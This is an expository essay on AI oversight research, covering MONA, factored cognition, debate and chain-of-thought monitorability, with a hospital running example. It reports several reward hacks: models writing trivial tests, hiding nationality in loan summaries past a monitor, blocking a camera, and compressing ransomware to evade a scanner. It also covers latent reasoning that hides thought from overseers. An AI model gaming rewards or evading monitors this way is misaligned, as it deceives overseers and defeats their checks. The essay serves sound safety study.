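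Her approval would not be enough if the adviser still received credit for rewards from later steps. Adding her approval to the ordinary totals gives 2.85 for the phone calls and 9 for Ward 6, so the adviser would still reserve the ward. This is Farquhar and colleagues' main criticism of process supervision as developers usually practise it. A system that receives both step-by-step ratings and credit for later rewards learns steps that look good and also lead to a high score, including by means the overseer would reject.

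The change to the training procedure is small. After recording the system's attempts, the developers split each one into single steps, add the overseer's approval to each step's reward, and train as usual.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove what the system has an incentive to control. By their definition, it has an incentive to control something when its action affects that thing, which in turn affects the reward for the action. Ordinary training therefore creates incentives to control every later situation and reward. MONA creates them only for the present situation, reward and approval, so the system can still gain by making the overseer think too well of a proposal.

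### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small tasks. Both methods received the same rewards and differed only in how they assigned credit for those rewards to actions.

In the first task, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short programming problems. It wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give, and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model judged whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program earned reward for passing the model's own tests, minus a small penalty for length. The model was already too good at these problems to improve much, so the team told it to act as a bad programmer at the start.

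After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version was exploiting the gap in coverage. When a problem asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The tests were correct, but its program passed them all by returning the list unchanged. The MONA version wrote a program that sorted the list. It was also rewarded for passing its tests, but that reward didn't count towards the earlier step of writing them, so it gained nothing from making them easy. It scored lower than the ordinary version on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests that the team had kept out of training.

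The second task was to accept or reject loan applications. The model first summarised an application, then made its decision from the summary alone. The team invented the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the decision that would be rewarded, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned nationality. With 1 point for a rewarded decision and −1 for any other, a model that ignored nationality could average at most

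0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4

The MONA version scored about 0.4. The ordinary version scored higher, because it had learned to pass nationality through its summaries in a disguised form that the monitor did not catch. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality on each application. The ordinary version's score fell sharply, while the MONA version's stayed about the same.

The third task was a game on a four-by-four grid. The player was supposed to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. Each box earned 1 point, so a player could earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. The team calculated the approval from a strategy that pushed in only one box. With this approval, MONA produced the intended behaviour, while training that looked further ahead produced players that blocked the camera. MONA also corrected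 a player that initially blocked the camera every time, so it can remove the trick after a system has learned it as well as keep a system from discovering it.

The grid also allowed intermediate settings, which count the rewards for the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, players needed to look further ahead to finish the task, but even with large errors, some settings produced good play without blocked cameras. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, training could safely look further ahead. To use this in practice, a developer would need to know how many steps the shortest harmful trick takes, which nobody knows for a new trick.

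These results are good evidence that cutting off later credit removes the incentive to set up a trick in advance. They are weaker evidence about human understanding, because no person approved any of the steps. Language models scored the tests and summaries, and a calculation supplied the approval in the game. The team also designed the tasks to make reward hacking likely and easy to see. In a fourth task, the team expected ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning auctions at very low prices. The bidders tried this but never settled on it, and the team reports the experiment as inconclusive.

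### What the overseer may consult

The protection weakens as approval comes to depend more on results. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer forms her approval | What this would mean at the hospital |
|---|---|
| She predicts how she would finish the task herself. | She approves a step only if it helps with a plan she could carry out. |
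| She predicts how useful the step will be if the AI continues. | She approves the phone calls because she sees why they would help, and leaves later details to the adviser. |
| She asks a more powerful predictor. | She pays expert forecasters to estimate the effect on readmissions. |
| She finishes the task herself and uses the result. | She takes over after the adviser's first step and scores it by the rate she achieves. |
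| She has the AI finish the task in a simulator. | She scores the step by the readmission rate in a simulated hospital. |
| She has the AI finish the task in the real world. | She waits for the hospital's actual rate. |

The last option is ordinary reinforcement learning with extra work. The team expects that predicting how useful a step will be, without seeing what the AI does next, will often be the right choice. This restricts the AI less than asking the overseer to plan the whole task, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one.

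The loan task shows how results can still affect the approval. In one version, a copy of the model that training never changed read each summary and made the decision, and the score for that decision became the approval for the summary. The model that wrote the summaries had no later step of its own to prepare for, but it soon learned to write them in ways that led the other copy to decide by nationality. A model could likewise steer an overseer who finishes a task herself.

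An overseer who bases her approval on a more powerful predictor's forecasts can reward plans she doesn't understand, even though she doesn't wait for a result. Suppose the hospital's forecasters have seen similar ward changes elsewhere and correctly predict a drop of ten points. If the head of discharge planning enters their forecasts as her approval, reserving Ward 6 scores 10 and the phone calls score 2. The adviser learns to reserve the ward, just as it would under ordinary training, and the head still doesn't know why the plan works. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem with a prediction market, where people bet on the result of a decision. Traders might spot the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary after seeing only the high price.

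The original paper allowed the overseer to use prediction markets as a source of approval, provided she worried about whether the predictor shared her aims. The team later ruled out using a highly accurate predictor to see the future and then rating what it shows, because feedback about the future should pass only through routes that a trusted person can imagine and approve of.

This is an unusually clear example of a deliberate comprehensibility limit. The hospital has a better forecast but refuses to train on it because the overseer can't follow how the predicted gain would happen. In the discussion of a blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, someone who worked on the project proposed a similar rule for people who rate an AI's reasoning. Under it, raters would mark down a leap they don't understand, even if it is correct, and prefer a longer series of steps that each make sense.

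### How good does the approval have to be?

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) took up this question in the camera game. The paper first confirms the original contrast using data the DeepMind team released. In those runs, by the end of ordinary training, players blocked the camera 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. For MONA with perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath reran a simpler version of the experiment, but these percentages come from the original team's runs, so they are not independent evidence.

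Heath then built several imperfect overseers. One kind learned from examples of play. It consisted of two small models, one estimating the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour and the other the probability that it belonged to a hack:

approval = P(intended) − P(hack)

In the best run with such an overseer, the player never blocked the camera, but it completed the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The rest of the time, it mostly did nothing useful. Heath points out that a player that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack.

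This run had 1,536 training steps, while the original runs had about a million. With more training, the player might have learned to do the task or to block the camera. Most of the settings also had only one run. The learned overseer had help that a real one would lack, because its training examples identified hacks, and MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise them. The experiment provides a way to study imperfect approval, but it doesn't yet show how imperfect the approval can be before MONA becomes useless or unsafe.

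### The reward a developer gives up

A system trained with MONA will almost always earn less of the measured reward than one trained to maximise it. Whether that is a real loss depends on what the reward measures. In the programming task, the extra reward from ordinary training came from worthless tests, and the MONA version wrote better programs. In Go, the lower reward would be a real loss, and Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make a move like AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible to learn.

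A system trained this way can still outperform its overseer. The team proves that with ideal approval MONA finds the best possible strategy. Nobody has ideal approval, so a second result is more useful. Suppose the overseer scores each step by how well an expert would do if the expert took over immediately afterwards. A system that optimises this score perfectly will do at least as well as the expert, because at every step it can choose something better than the expert's own choice. A system that copied the expert perfectly would only match the expert. Beyond these proofs, a MONA system could also work much faster than people, or find a new strategy and explain to the overseer why it should work.

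Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of 2025. They thought the risks were limited and that developers could still catch most reward hacking by monitoring. They expect monitoring to become less reliable as systems improve, particularly if developers also train against the monitor. In their example, an AI trained to make money on a computer discovers that it can send ransomware by email, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If ordinary training penalized the AI when the scanner caught it, the AI could learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. Under MONA, the AI would get no reward for compressing the code unless doing so looked like a good idea to the overseer. The overseer would not have to think of the trick beforehand.

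A hospital could similarly use ordinary training for scheduling cleaners, where a bad plan does little harm and is easy to notice, and accept the lower performance of approval-based training for decisions about who gets a bed.

### When the overseer approves of the wrong things

In the discussion of Farquhar and colleagues' blog post, a reader asked whether this training would just produce actions that look good to the judges and achieve nothing. A member of the team answered with the example of an AI booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but she would then see the wrong page, approve going back, and be unlikely to repeat the mistake. The assistant would be somewhat inefficient but still useful. The team member would also let her see the immediate effect of each click, which seems mostly safe and would prevent many simple errors.

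This works well for websites, where a mistake appears on the next screen, but the head of discharge planning may have to wait months to find out that a checklist does nothing. MONA is the same idea as the version of process supervision Byrnes learned from Karnofsky, so Byrnes's objection that an AI would learn to oversell its proposals also applies to MONA.

An overseer also can't read everything a fast system writes. The project member who wanted to mark down unexplained leaps suggested having AI debaters argue about each step until the human rater is convinced. A debater might point out that an impressive step only rephrases something from much earlier. Another AI would learn to imitate the rater's verdicts and provide the approval scores, while people continued to check its training. This makes the method practical for long tasks, but a learned judge then scores the system in the overseer's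 place, with the weaknesses that led DeepSeek to avoid such judges.

### The difference from ordinary training on human ratings

Developers already train chatbots on people's ratings of individual replies, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. If each reply earns credit only for its own rating, this method is very close to MONA. It then discourages long-term schemes for the same reason and leaves the same incentive to flatter the rater.

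MONA adds an immediate reward from the task itself, such as the result of running a program, and lets developers extend credit over a few steps if they think this is safe. It also requires the user to rate each step by what she expected of it at the time. A user who gives a thumbs up after an AI has spent a week on a project is rating the outcome. If training passes that rating back to everything the AI did during the week, it is ordinary reinforcement learning with a human rating as the final reward.

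### Tricks that fit inside one step

Even perfect myopic training does not guarantee safe behaviour. A system might find the first part of a trick by accident because that part also looks good by itself, or it might act on the kind of long-term aims that worry Byrnes. Farquhar and colleagues consider finding a harmful trick by accident much less dangerous than training a system to search for one. They also show that a system can sometimes earn more by looking less far ahead. In a small problem they construct, a system that looks one step ahead scores 91, the highest possible, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

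A more immediate problem is a trick that takes only one step, which MONA does not discourage. In the programming task, some versions of the model wrote programs that recognised each test and returned the expected answer instead of solving the problem. A penalty for long programs removed the trick's advantage in the final experiment, but the team had to know about the trick to choose a suitable penalty.

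The same thing could happen at the hospital if a single proposal covered both reserving Ward 6 and moving the patients there. The ten-point drop would then count as immediate reward. Even with no approval from the overseer, the proposal would score 10, compared with 1.5 for the phone calls, so training with MONA would lead the adviser to make it. The hospital could leave the official rate out of the immediate reward, but the adviser could still hide the ward's effect among fifty sensible measures in one long proposal.

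Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise developers to keep each step small enough that an overseer can evaluate it accurately and that it cannot do unacceptable damage by itself. A step might be a fairly long piece of work for a weak system but might have to be very short for one far more capable than people, and the researchers do not know how short.

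## Building AI reasoning from steps a person could take

Short steps are easier to judge, but it isn't obvious how an adviser that can think for only a few minutes at a time could do much for a hospital. Factored cognition is an attempt to complete large tasks by combining many such steps. In Ought's *Factored Cognition*, the steps are mostly independent, and the people who do them don't know the overall task.

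Stuhlmüller set out the procedure in a 2018 talk about the project at Ought. Each question goes to one worker, who has perhaps 15 minutes to answer it or to write sub-questions for other workers. At the hospital this might go as follows:

1. The head of discharge planning asks, "How could we prevent more readmissions of heart patients?"
2. The first worker writes five sub-questions, including "Why do heart patients return to this hospital?" and "Which remedies have other hospitals tried?"
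3. The worker who receives "Why do heart patients return to this hospital?" has never seen the original question. One of her own sub-questions is "How many of these 40 patients had mixed up their medicines?"
4. Nobody can read 40 records in 15 minutes, so the next worker sends each record to a different person and counts the answers. Eleven patients had mixed up their medicines.
5. Each worker combines the answers she receives into an answer to her own question, until the first worker can recommend phone calls from a nurse.

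A patient's record may run to hundreds of pages, so workers pass each other references to documents and open only the parts they need.

Because the workers are separate and have little time, nobody builds up private knowledge or a private plan. Everything that passes between them is in writing. Stuhlmüller argues that any bad outcome would have to come from "a sequence of human-endorsed reasoning steps". He considers this a much better starting point than training a system on its results alone, though far from a guarantee of good behaviour.

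### People consulting copies of themselves

In 2016 Christiano described an idealised version of this process. Hugh, the overseer from his essays on approval, has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Nobody can build such a machine, but researchers can use HCH to ask what a person could work out with a great deal of help from copies of himself.

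These trees grow quickly. If every worker asks five sub-questions, and this continues for four levels below the first worker, the number of workers is

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

At 15 minutes each, they do about 195 hours of work, or nearly five full-time weeks for one person. In Ought's own thought experiment, each worker has 100 assistants, so three levels of assistants would bring the total to 1,010,101 workers and about 250,000 hours of work.

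No hospital could pay for that, and Ought did not expect anyone to. It planned to record how people answer small questions, train a model to imitate them, and have the model answer most of the questions. A developer could then train another model to give the whole tree's answers directly, which researchers call *distillation*. That model could serve as the worker in a new tree. Stuhlmüller was willing to design enormously expensive trees because a trained model would only have to approximate their answers.

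Distillation is a problem for anyone who wanted small steps so that they could read them. When a model does the job of one worker, the tree leaves a complete written record, but a model that imitates the whole tree produces only the final answer, by a calculation no one can follow. A reader of Stuhlmüller's talk asked why anyone should cut a question into small pieces and then discard them. One reason is that a tree might answer questions too hard for any small group of experts, and so supply training examples that people could not write directly. But a hospital that used the distilled model would get a recommendation without any steps to check. The readable tree would have served as training data, like the human essays and textbooks that language models learn from today.

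### Understanding each step without understanding the whole

Even with a complete record, every step can be understandable while nobody understands the whole. The first worker in the 781-person tree reads five answers. She doesn't know what the 775 workers below those five did, and they don't know what she was asked.

Suppose one worker is asked, "On which ward do returning patients have the fewest recorded readmissions?" and correctly answers Ward 6. Another worker correctly reports that Ward 6 has free beds. The first worker combines these answers and recommends sending returning patients to Ward 6. An auditor could open any workspace and find a sensible question with a true answer. But nobody found out about Ward 6's software, because they didn't ask why the ward has so few recorded readmissions.

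A person understands a step if she can judge whether it follows from the information the worker had. To understand the whole, she must also be able to explain why the steps together should produce the result and when they would fail to. By the tests Barrett and colleagues propose, the first worker understands the Ward 6 plan poorly, because she could not predict what would happen if another ward admitted the same patients.

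Process supervision, factored cognition and the usual form of MONA are all meant to make individual steps understandable. MONA's strictest form of approval, in which the overseer accepts only steps towards a plan she could carry out herself, comes closer to making the whole plan understandable. HCH is meant to give the answer Hugh would have reached with enough help. That may be a good reason to trust the answer if Hugh is careful and honest, but neither he nor anyone else necessarily understands how the tree reached it.

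Whether people need to understand the individual steps or the whole depends on the reason for the limit. An auditor looking for a forged patient count can do much of the job by inspecting steps, but the head of discharge planning needs to understand the whole to decide whether the plan is what the hospital wants.

### Trying it with people

Ought and its collaborators first tried dividing up work among people, because the language models of 2018 were too weak. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans, reports an experiment with puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. One easy example is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who had not seen them.

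The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked for 48 hours in total and solved four. A player working alone would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay spent an average of 72 minutes on each, though some puzzles got much more time than others. The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in one line of code was still there when the puzzle reached the last of them, because it was too hard to find in ten minutes.

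One player recalled opening ten-page documents that took the full ten minutes to read. He made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. The experiment is weak evidence of how well a practised team would do, and Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare relay and solo work. The relay also differed from a tree of separate questions, because each player saw the entire puzzle.

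Ought (2020) tested small steps more directly in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very probably true or very probably false. The expert then built an argument for the claim from smaller claims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of an argument. If the judges found any step unlikely to hold, the whole argument failed.

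Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, they accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, so 69% of their verdicts were right. But the researchers chose the best-performing method of combining the judges' ratings after seeing the data, and two other methods gave 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps, even though each argument had only about four steps.

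Some of the mistakes came from the missing context. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, Ebert called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", which makes the claim look plausible. He meant immature people in their twenties, and a reader of the whole review could have worked that out from details such as one character's college degree. No short quotation contained enough of those details to correct the impression. As on Ward 6, a judge could respond sensibly to everything she was shown and still help to approve a false conclusion.

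### Trying it with GPT-3

EleutherAI, an open research group, tried the idea on GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was poor at arithmetic, so the researchers gave it nested sums such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. In one condition it had to give the answer at once. In the other, worked examples showed it how to simplify one bracket or operation at a time. They also tried functions defined in terms of other functions, where each question branched into several smaller ones. The table shows how often GPT-3 was right:

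| Depth | Sums, step by step | Sums, directly | Functions, in parts | Functions, directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.40% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 39.45% | 4.40% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.20% | 1.60% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Small steps helped a lot at every depth. The extra computation of a longer answer does not explain the gain, since padding the direct questions with blank space made the results slightly worse. But accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew, because one wrong step usually made the answer wrong.

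The method failed on multiple-choice word problems, where GPT-3 scored about 22% with five options, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. The worked solutions often left out the key idea, such as that distance is speed multiplied by time, so the model still had to supply it. Current models are far better at such problems, and these results now matter mainly for the two weaknesses they exposed: errors that build up, and steps that are still too large.

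### A million steps without an error

A little arithmetic shows how serious the first weakness is. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, and all of them must be right, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Now suppose three workers do each step independently and the majority decides. The chance that at least two are right is

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 ≈ 0.9997

and the chance that all 100 steps succeed rises to about 97%. If the 781-worker tree needed every worker to be right, voting would raise its chance of success from about 0.04% to 79%.

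Voting helps much less when workers make the same mistakes. If all three workers share half of their errors, the 100 steps succeed only about 60% of the time. Three copies of one model may well share their mistakes, as three doctors who learned from the same faulty textbook would.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out all the moves in one go did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

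The team gave every move to a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move with the new positions. The system kept asking for answers until one of them led every other by *k* votes. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and there is only one wrong answer it could lose to, the vote picks the right one with probability

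pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, a vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion steps, so the system would have a 99.9% chance of solving the full puzzle. Without voting, a model that erred once in a thousand moves would almost certainly fail. The real system made every move correctly.

Meyerson and colleagues tested for shared mistakes by running the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full run, the model gave two wrong answers in a row on more moves than independent errors would explain. Many of these answers were very long or in the wrong format, both signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system discarded such answers and generated new ones, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

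The task suited the method unusually well because every move has one right answer, which makes votes easy to compare, and because the researchers supplied the strategy. They distinguish *execution* (carrying out a plan) from *insight* (coming up with one), and they tested only execution. Hospital work mostly requires insight. Ten workers asked what could go wrong with a discharge plan may give ten different good answers, so a majority vote would be useless.

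The puzzle also shows that a long process is easiest to understand when people can understand the plan that produces its steps. Checking every move, at ten seconds each, would take a person about a year and a half of full-time work. But the strategy fits in a paragraph, so anyone who has learned it understands the solution without reading the moves.

In more recent systems, the plan increasingly comes from the model. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) splits business tasks into small steps so that several agents can compare answers and vote on each one. *OneDayAgent* (2026) has a model turn an everyday request into an ordered list of subtasks, so that it doesn't become overloaded or drift from its goal. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) reports that models have little tendency to divide up work in these ways without training, and that reinforcement learning on a modest budget is too weak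 to teach it. Its researchers therefore used demonstrations to train a model to handle pieces separately when their order doesn't matter and to carry a running result forward when it does. They deliberately let the model choose and combine these methods as a task requires.

The developers wanted better performance, so none of this counts as a deliberate limit for the sake of comprehensibility. Dividing work does not always improve performance. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single model with divided systems on questions that require several linked inferences, and reports that the single model did better when both had the same thinking budget. In one of the divided systems, each worker saw the question, the plan and the earlier results, but had instructions to think only about its own step.

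Meyerson and colleagues see safety benefits. An agent that sees only one small step is easier to confine and audit, and several independent agents working on each step would find it harder to conspire. Small models can also do most of the work, which avoids some risks of powerful ones. A drawback is that the worker who counts free beds on Ward 6 can't object to the overall plan, because she doesn't know about it.

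### Keeping the whole system within the human range

Factored cognition was meant to produce systems that eventually surpass people. In February 2023, Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, proposed restricting the whole system as well as its parts. Its *Cognitive Emulation* calls for AI that is "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Such a system need not copy the brain and could use neural networks or ordinary code, as long as its reasoning followed steps a human thinker would take and nothing else important went on in the background.

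Conjecture uses the term "Magic" for any computation that works for reasons nobody understands. It accepts that a useful system will contain some, but wants developers to use as little as possible and to keep track of where it is. Similarly, the programming language Rust forbids certain operations that can cause memory errors unless a programmer marks the code as "unsafe", so a reviewer knows which code to check.

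The purpose is to know in advance what a system can do. People kept discovering new abilities in GPT-3 long after its release, and a developer who can't list a model's abilities can't tell when it has acquired a dangerous one. A system that reasoned like a person should have roughly a person's abilities and fail in roughly human ways. Conjecture suggests a test in which emulations should be able to replace the people in any scheme without much change in how the scheme works. If the hospital replaced a discharge planner with an emulation, the rules and audits that restrain the planner should restrain the emulation too.

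Cognitive Emulation deliberately limits AI capability to keep systems comprehensible. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) says that the resulting systems would not be as powerful as a superintelligence, and adds, "this is the point". The design rules out swarms of agents, since a million human-level workers might together do things no person could predict. It also rules out training a whole system from end to end on its results. Conjecture concedes that its path is slower, and points out that AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, was simpler and much stronger than Deep Blue, which needed a great deal of hand-built chess knowledge.

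One critic of the original proposal argued that people have not learned to run even human institutions safely, citing the race between AI companies. Conjecture claims only that people have long experience of what human reasoning does and how to contain it, not that it is inherently safe. That experience is with minds that work at human speed and can't be copied, so it would be less useful to a hospital running an emulation of a planner at a thousand times human speed.

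Conjecture published few technical details because it worried about helping competitors. A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows the human reasoning process well enough to write most of it down. Conjecture itself says that much of human intuition currently counts as "Magic".

### Steps that a person can take but not explain

Intuition is also a problem for factored cognition. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah illustrates this with the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. When Ramanujan heard a hard problem, he would sense that the answer was a continued fraction, ask himself which one, and the answer would come to him. It is hard to see how anyone could have divided that process into 15-minute questions for other people.

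Rafael Harth's essay *Intuition* argues that all thinking consists of steps people cannot observe, or *primitives*. Most people know at once what 5 × 8 is, for example, but they can't observe how their brains produce the answer. On this view, reasoning is a series of primitives, and Ramanujan's were much larger than most people's. A tree of workers can divide a task only down to its workers' primitives. People usually acquire new primitives through years of practice, so a worker with 15 minutes can't learn many.

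Stuhlmüller accepts that this is a hard case, and gives the example of a problem halfway through a mathematics textbook, which a reader can solve only because she has done the earlier exercises. A tree of short tasks can in principle run any computer program, so the question is whether those tasks can together find the right program. He suggests that workers could write a detailed account of the textbook's ideas to replace the reader's practice, but says he isn't sure how.

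The workers in a tree could instead be experts. The hospital might use nurses who have planned discharges for twenty years and can often tell which patients will be back within the month. This would make the answers better but not necessarily easier to understand, because a nurse may not be able to explain how she knows. The hospital could compare her past predictions with what happened, but it would then be trusting her results, as it might trust an opaque model that had done well. Steps a person can take therefore guarantee less understanding than they seem to. This is less of a problem for a step like counting medicine errors, where the worker can show her evidence.

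### Flaws that nobody can locate

In 2020 Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano and colleagues reported a problem with debate, a method in which two debaters argue for different answers and a human judge decides. They had hoped that an honest debater could always defeat a false argument by pointing to the wrong step. But in experiments with physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument so complicated that the honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not find the mistake. The researchers called this an *obfuscated argument*.

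They illustrate it with a number hundreds of digits long that is very hard to split into prime factors. A quick mathematical test can show that the number has factors without finding them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some value *X* and makes two claims:

1. The number has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. The number has no prime factor of *X* or more.

At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano's team thought a judge could learn to recognise this trick. They were more worried about the physics arguments, because these looked much like honest arguments, which can also be long and depend on every step.

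The same problem affects a tree of workers. Suppose one flawed step out of 781 makes the recommendation wrong. An auditor who checks 50 steps at random has about a 6% chance of finding it, and she would need to check 742 to have a 95% chance. A debater who could point to the flaw would save her this work, but when the argument is obfuscated, the debater can't locate it either.

One reply is to trust only arguments that would still hold if a few steps were wrong. If a recommendation could be wrong only when at least 40 of its 781 steps were wrong, an auditor who checked 50 steps at random would have about a 93% chance of finding a flaw in a wrong recommendation. The case for nurse phone calls might pass, because it rests on many patients' records and a few miscounts would not change it. Another reply is to require both sides to write out their full arguments in advance, which works when the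 arguments are short enough to write. Barnes and Christiano's team believed that many important decisions have no justification that is either short enough or robust enough. Under a comprehensibility limit, a hospital would have to refuse recommendations that lack such a justification, including some correct ones.

### When persuasive answers win

A very large tree might also develop a tendency that none of its workers has. Suppose a worker far down, who was asked about bed numbers, replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear about observation status, and argues for this passionately. Most workers would ignore the message, but if the argument is persuasive enough, the worker above passes it on, and so may the next one. A tree with millions of workers will produce many such messages, and the ones that reach the top will be those that people are most likely to repeat. The tree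 then selects for persuasive messages, although nobody asked for this and every worker meant well. The hospital's choice among four advisers involved a similar selection, but here it happens inside the reasoning.

The strength of this effect depends on the size of the tree and how much its workers can say to each other. It can only be small with 781 workers who mostly return numbers and short factual answers. Stuhlmüller notes that short messages reduce a class of security weaknesses, though he expects useful work to need somewhat longer ones. Workers who can check claims against the world would also help, since a moving argument about medicine errors matters little once somebody has counted the patients. Such checks are hardest for questions about the distant future or what the hospital should value, where a persuasive answer and a true one may look the same to everybody in the tree.

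## Keeping an AI's reasoning in readable language

The workers in a tree write everything down because they can't read one another's thoughts. A language model working alone has no coworkers to inform, but it still has to write things down when a problem is hard, and this gives its overseers a record to read. Developers adopted the practice mostly because it improved results. Some researchers want them to keep it even if models would be faster or more capable without it.

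### Why hard problems need written working

Nearly all leading language models are *transformers*. A transformer reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To choose each new token, it passes lists of numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results computed by the layers below it, for this token and for earlier ones. A result computed near the top can reach a lower layer only if the model writes it as a token, which then enters at the bottom when the model chooses the next one.

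This limits how far a model can get without writing. Suppose a network has 50 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the step before. If the model answers at once, its answer can rest on at most 50 steps in a row. If it writes 200 tokens first, the longest possible chain is

201 × 50 = 10,050 steps

and any chain of more than 50 steps has to pass through the text somewhere. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and many other organisations, therefore describe the text as the model's working memory. This would explain why padding the question with blank space did not help GPT-3 with nested sums, since blank space can't hold an intermediate result.

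Models learn how people use words from an enormous body of human writing, and they tend to use words the same way when they reason, though they could in principle use them as a private code. Korbak and colleagues believe that current systems must use the chain of thought as working memory for hard enough tasks, and that people can understand it by default. They call this the *externalized reasoning property*.

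Older chatbots also wrote out their reasoning when asked to think step by step, but their developers had trained them to look helpful and harmless in everything they wrote, including that reasoning. Developers of newer *reasoning models* mainly reward the final answer, so the reasoning before it only has to help the model reach that answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares this reasoning to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. A hospital might therefore learn things from its AI adviser's reasoning that the adviser's final report leaves out.

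### Reasoning that stays as numbers

Latent reasoning removes the need to write. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, describe how it usually works:

1. The model reads the question in the ordinary way.
2. Instead of choosing a token, it takes the list of numbers from its top layer and feeds it straight back in at the bottom.
3. It repeats this several times, then goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer.

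A model can pass far more information between reasoning steps through latent states than through text. A token chosen from a list of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072, while a latent state may contain thousands of numbers. A few latent states can replace a long written passage. This saves money, since written reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, but the overseer sees only the answer.

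The CODI training method uses a single network as both teacher and student. The teacher learns to write out the reasoning and the answer, while the student learns to give the answer after a few latent states. Training also pulls the student's activations just before the answer towards the teacher's. Another method, SIM-CoT, adds a decoder that learns to turn each latent state back into the written step it replaces.

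Ferreira and colleagues compared these methods in versions of one small model, Llama 3.2 with a billion parameters:

| How the model reasoned | School maths, correct | Everyday questions, correct |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| In text | 61.9% | 62.9% |
| Latent, trained with CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| Latent, trained with SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |

Reasoning in text still gave the best results in maths, where reasoning helped a great deal, so a developer who insisted on text there would have lost speed but not accuracy. Latent reasoning beat text on everyday questions, but this is poor evidence that the latent models reasoned better, because answering without any reasoning also beat text.

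Keeping an AI's reasoning in text is a comprehensibility limit only when a model that reasons in latent states would perform better and the developer refuses to build it because nobody could read its reasoning.

### The argument from oversight

The main reason to refuse is that overseers can catch errors and sabotage only in work they can follow. For written reasoning, the argument needs five premises:

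1. The most serious harms an AI could do require long chains of reasoning.
2. A model can carry out such chains only by writing them down.
3. It writes them in language that its overseer can follow.
4. The part that gives away a harmful purpose is in the text, not just in the network's internal numbers.
5. Somebody, or some program, reads the text in time to act.

Korbak and colleagues think severe harms that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection probably do require long reasoning, such as when an AI sabotages its developers' work or copies itself out of their computers. They consider it an open question whether severe harms in general require it, because people are giving AI systems more high-stakes jobs, and some of those allow harm that takes little thought. A hospital AI that only makes recommendations would need an elaborate plan to hurt many patients, but one that sets discharge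 dates directly might do so with a single wrong number.

How much a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on how developers build the network. Latent reasoning would end that need, and larger networks reduce it because they do more computation for each token and so can reason more without writing. As models grow, they will probably need written reasoning for fewer dangerous tasks, even if nobody adopts a new design.

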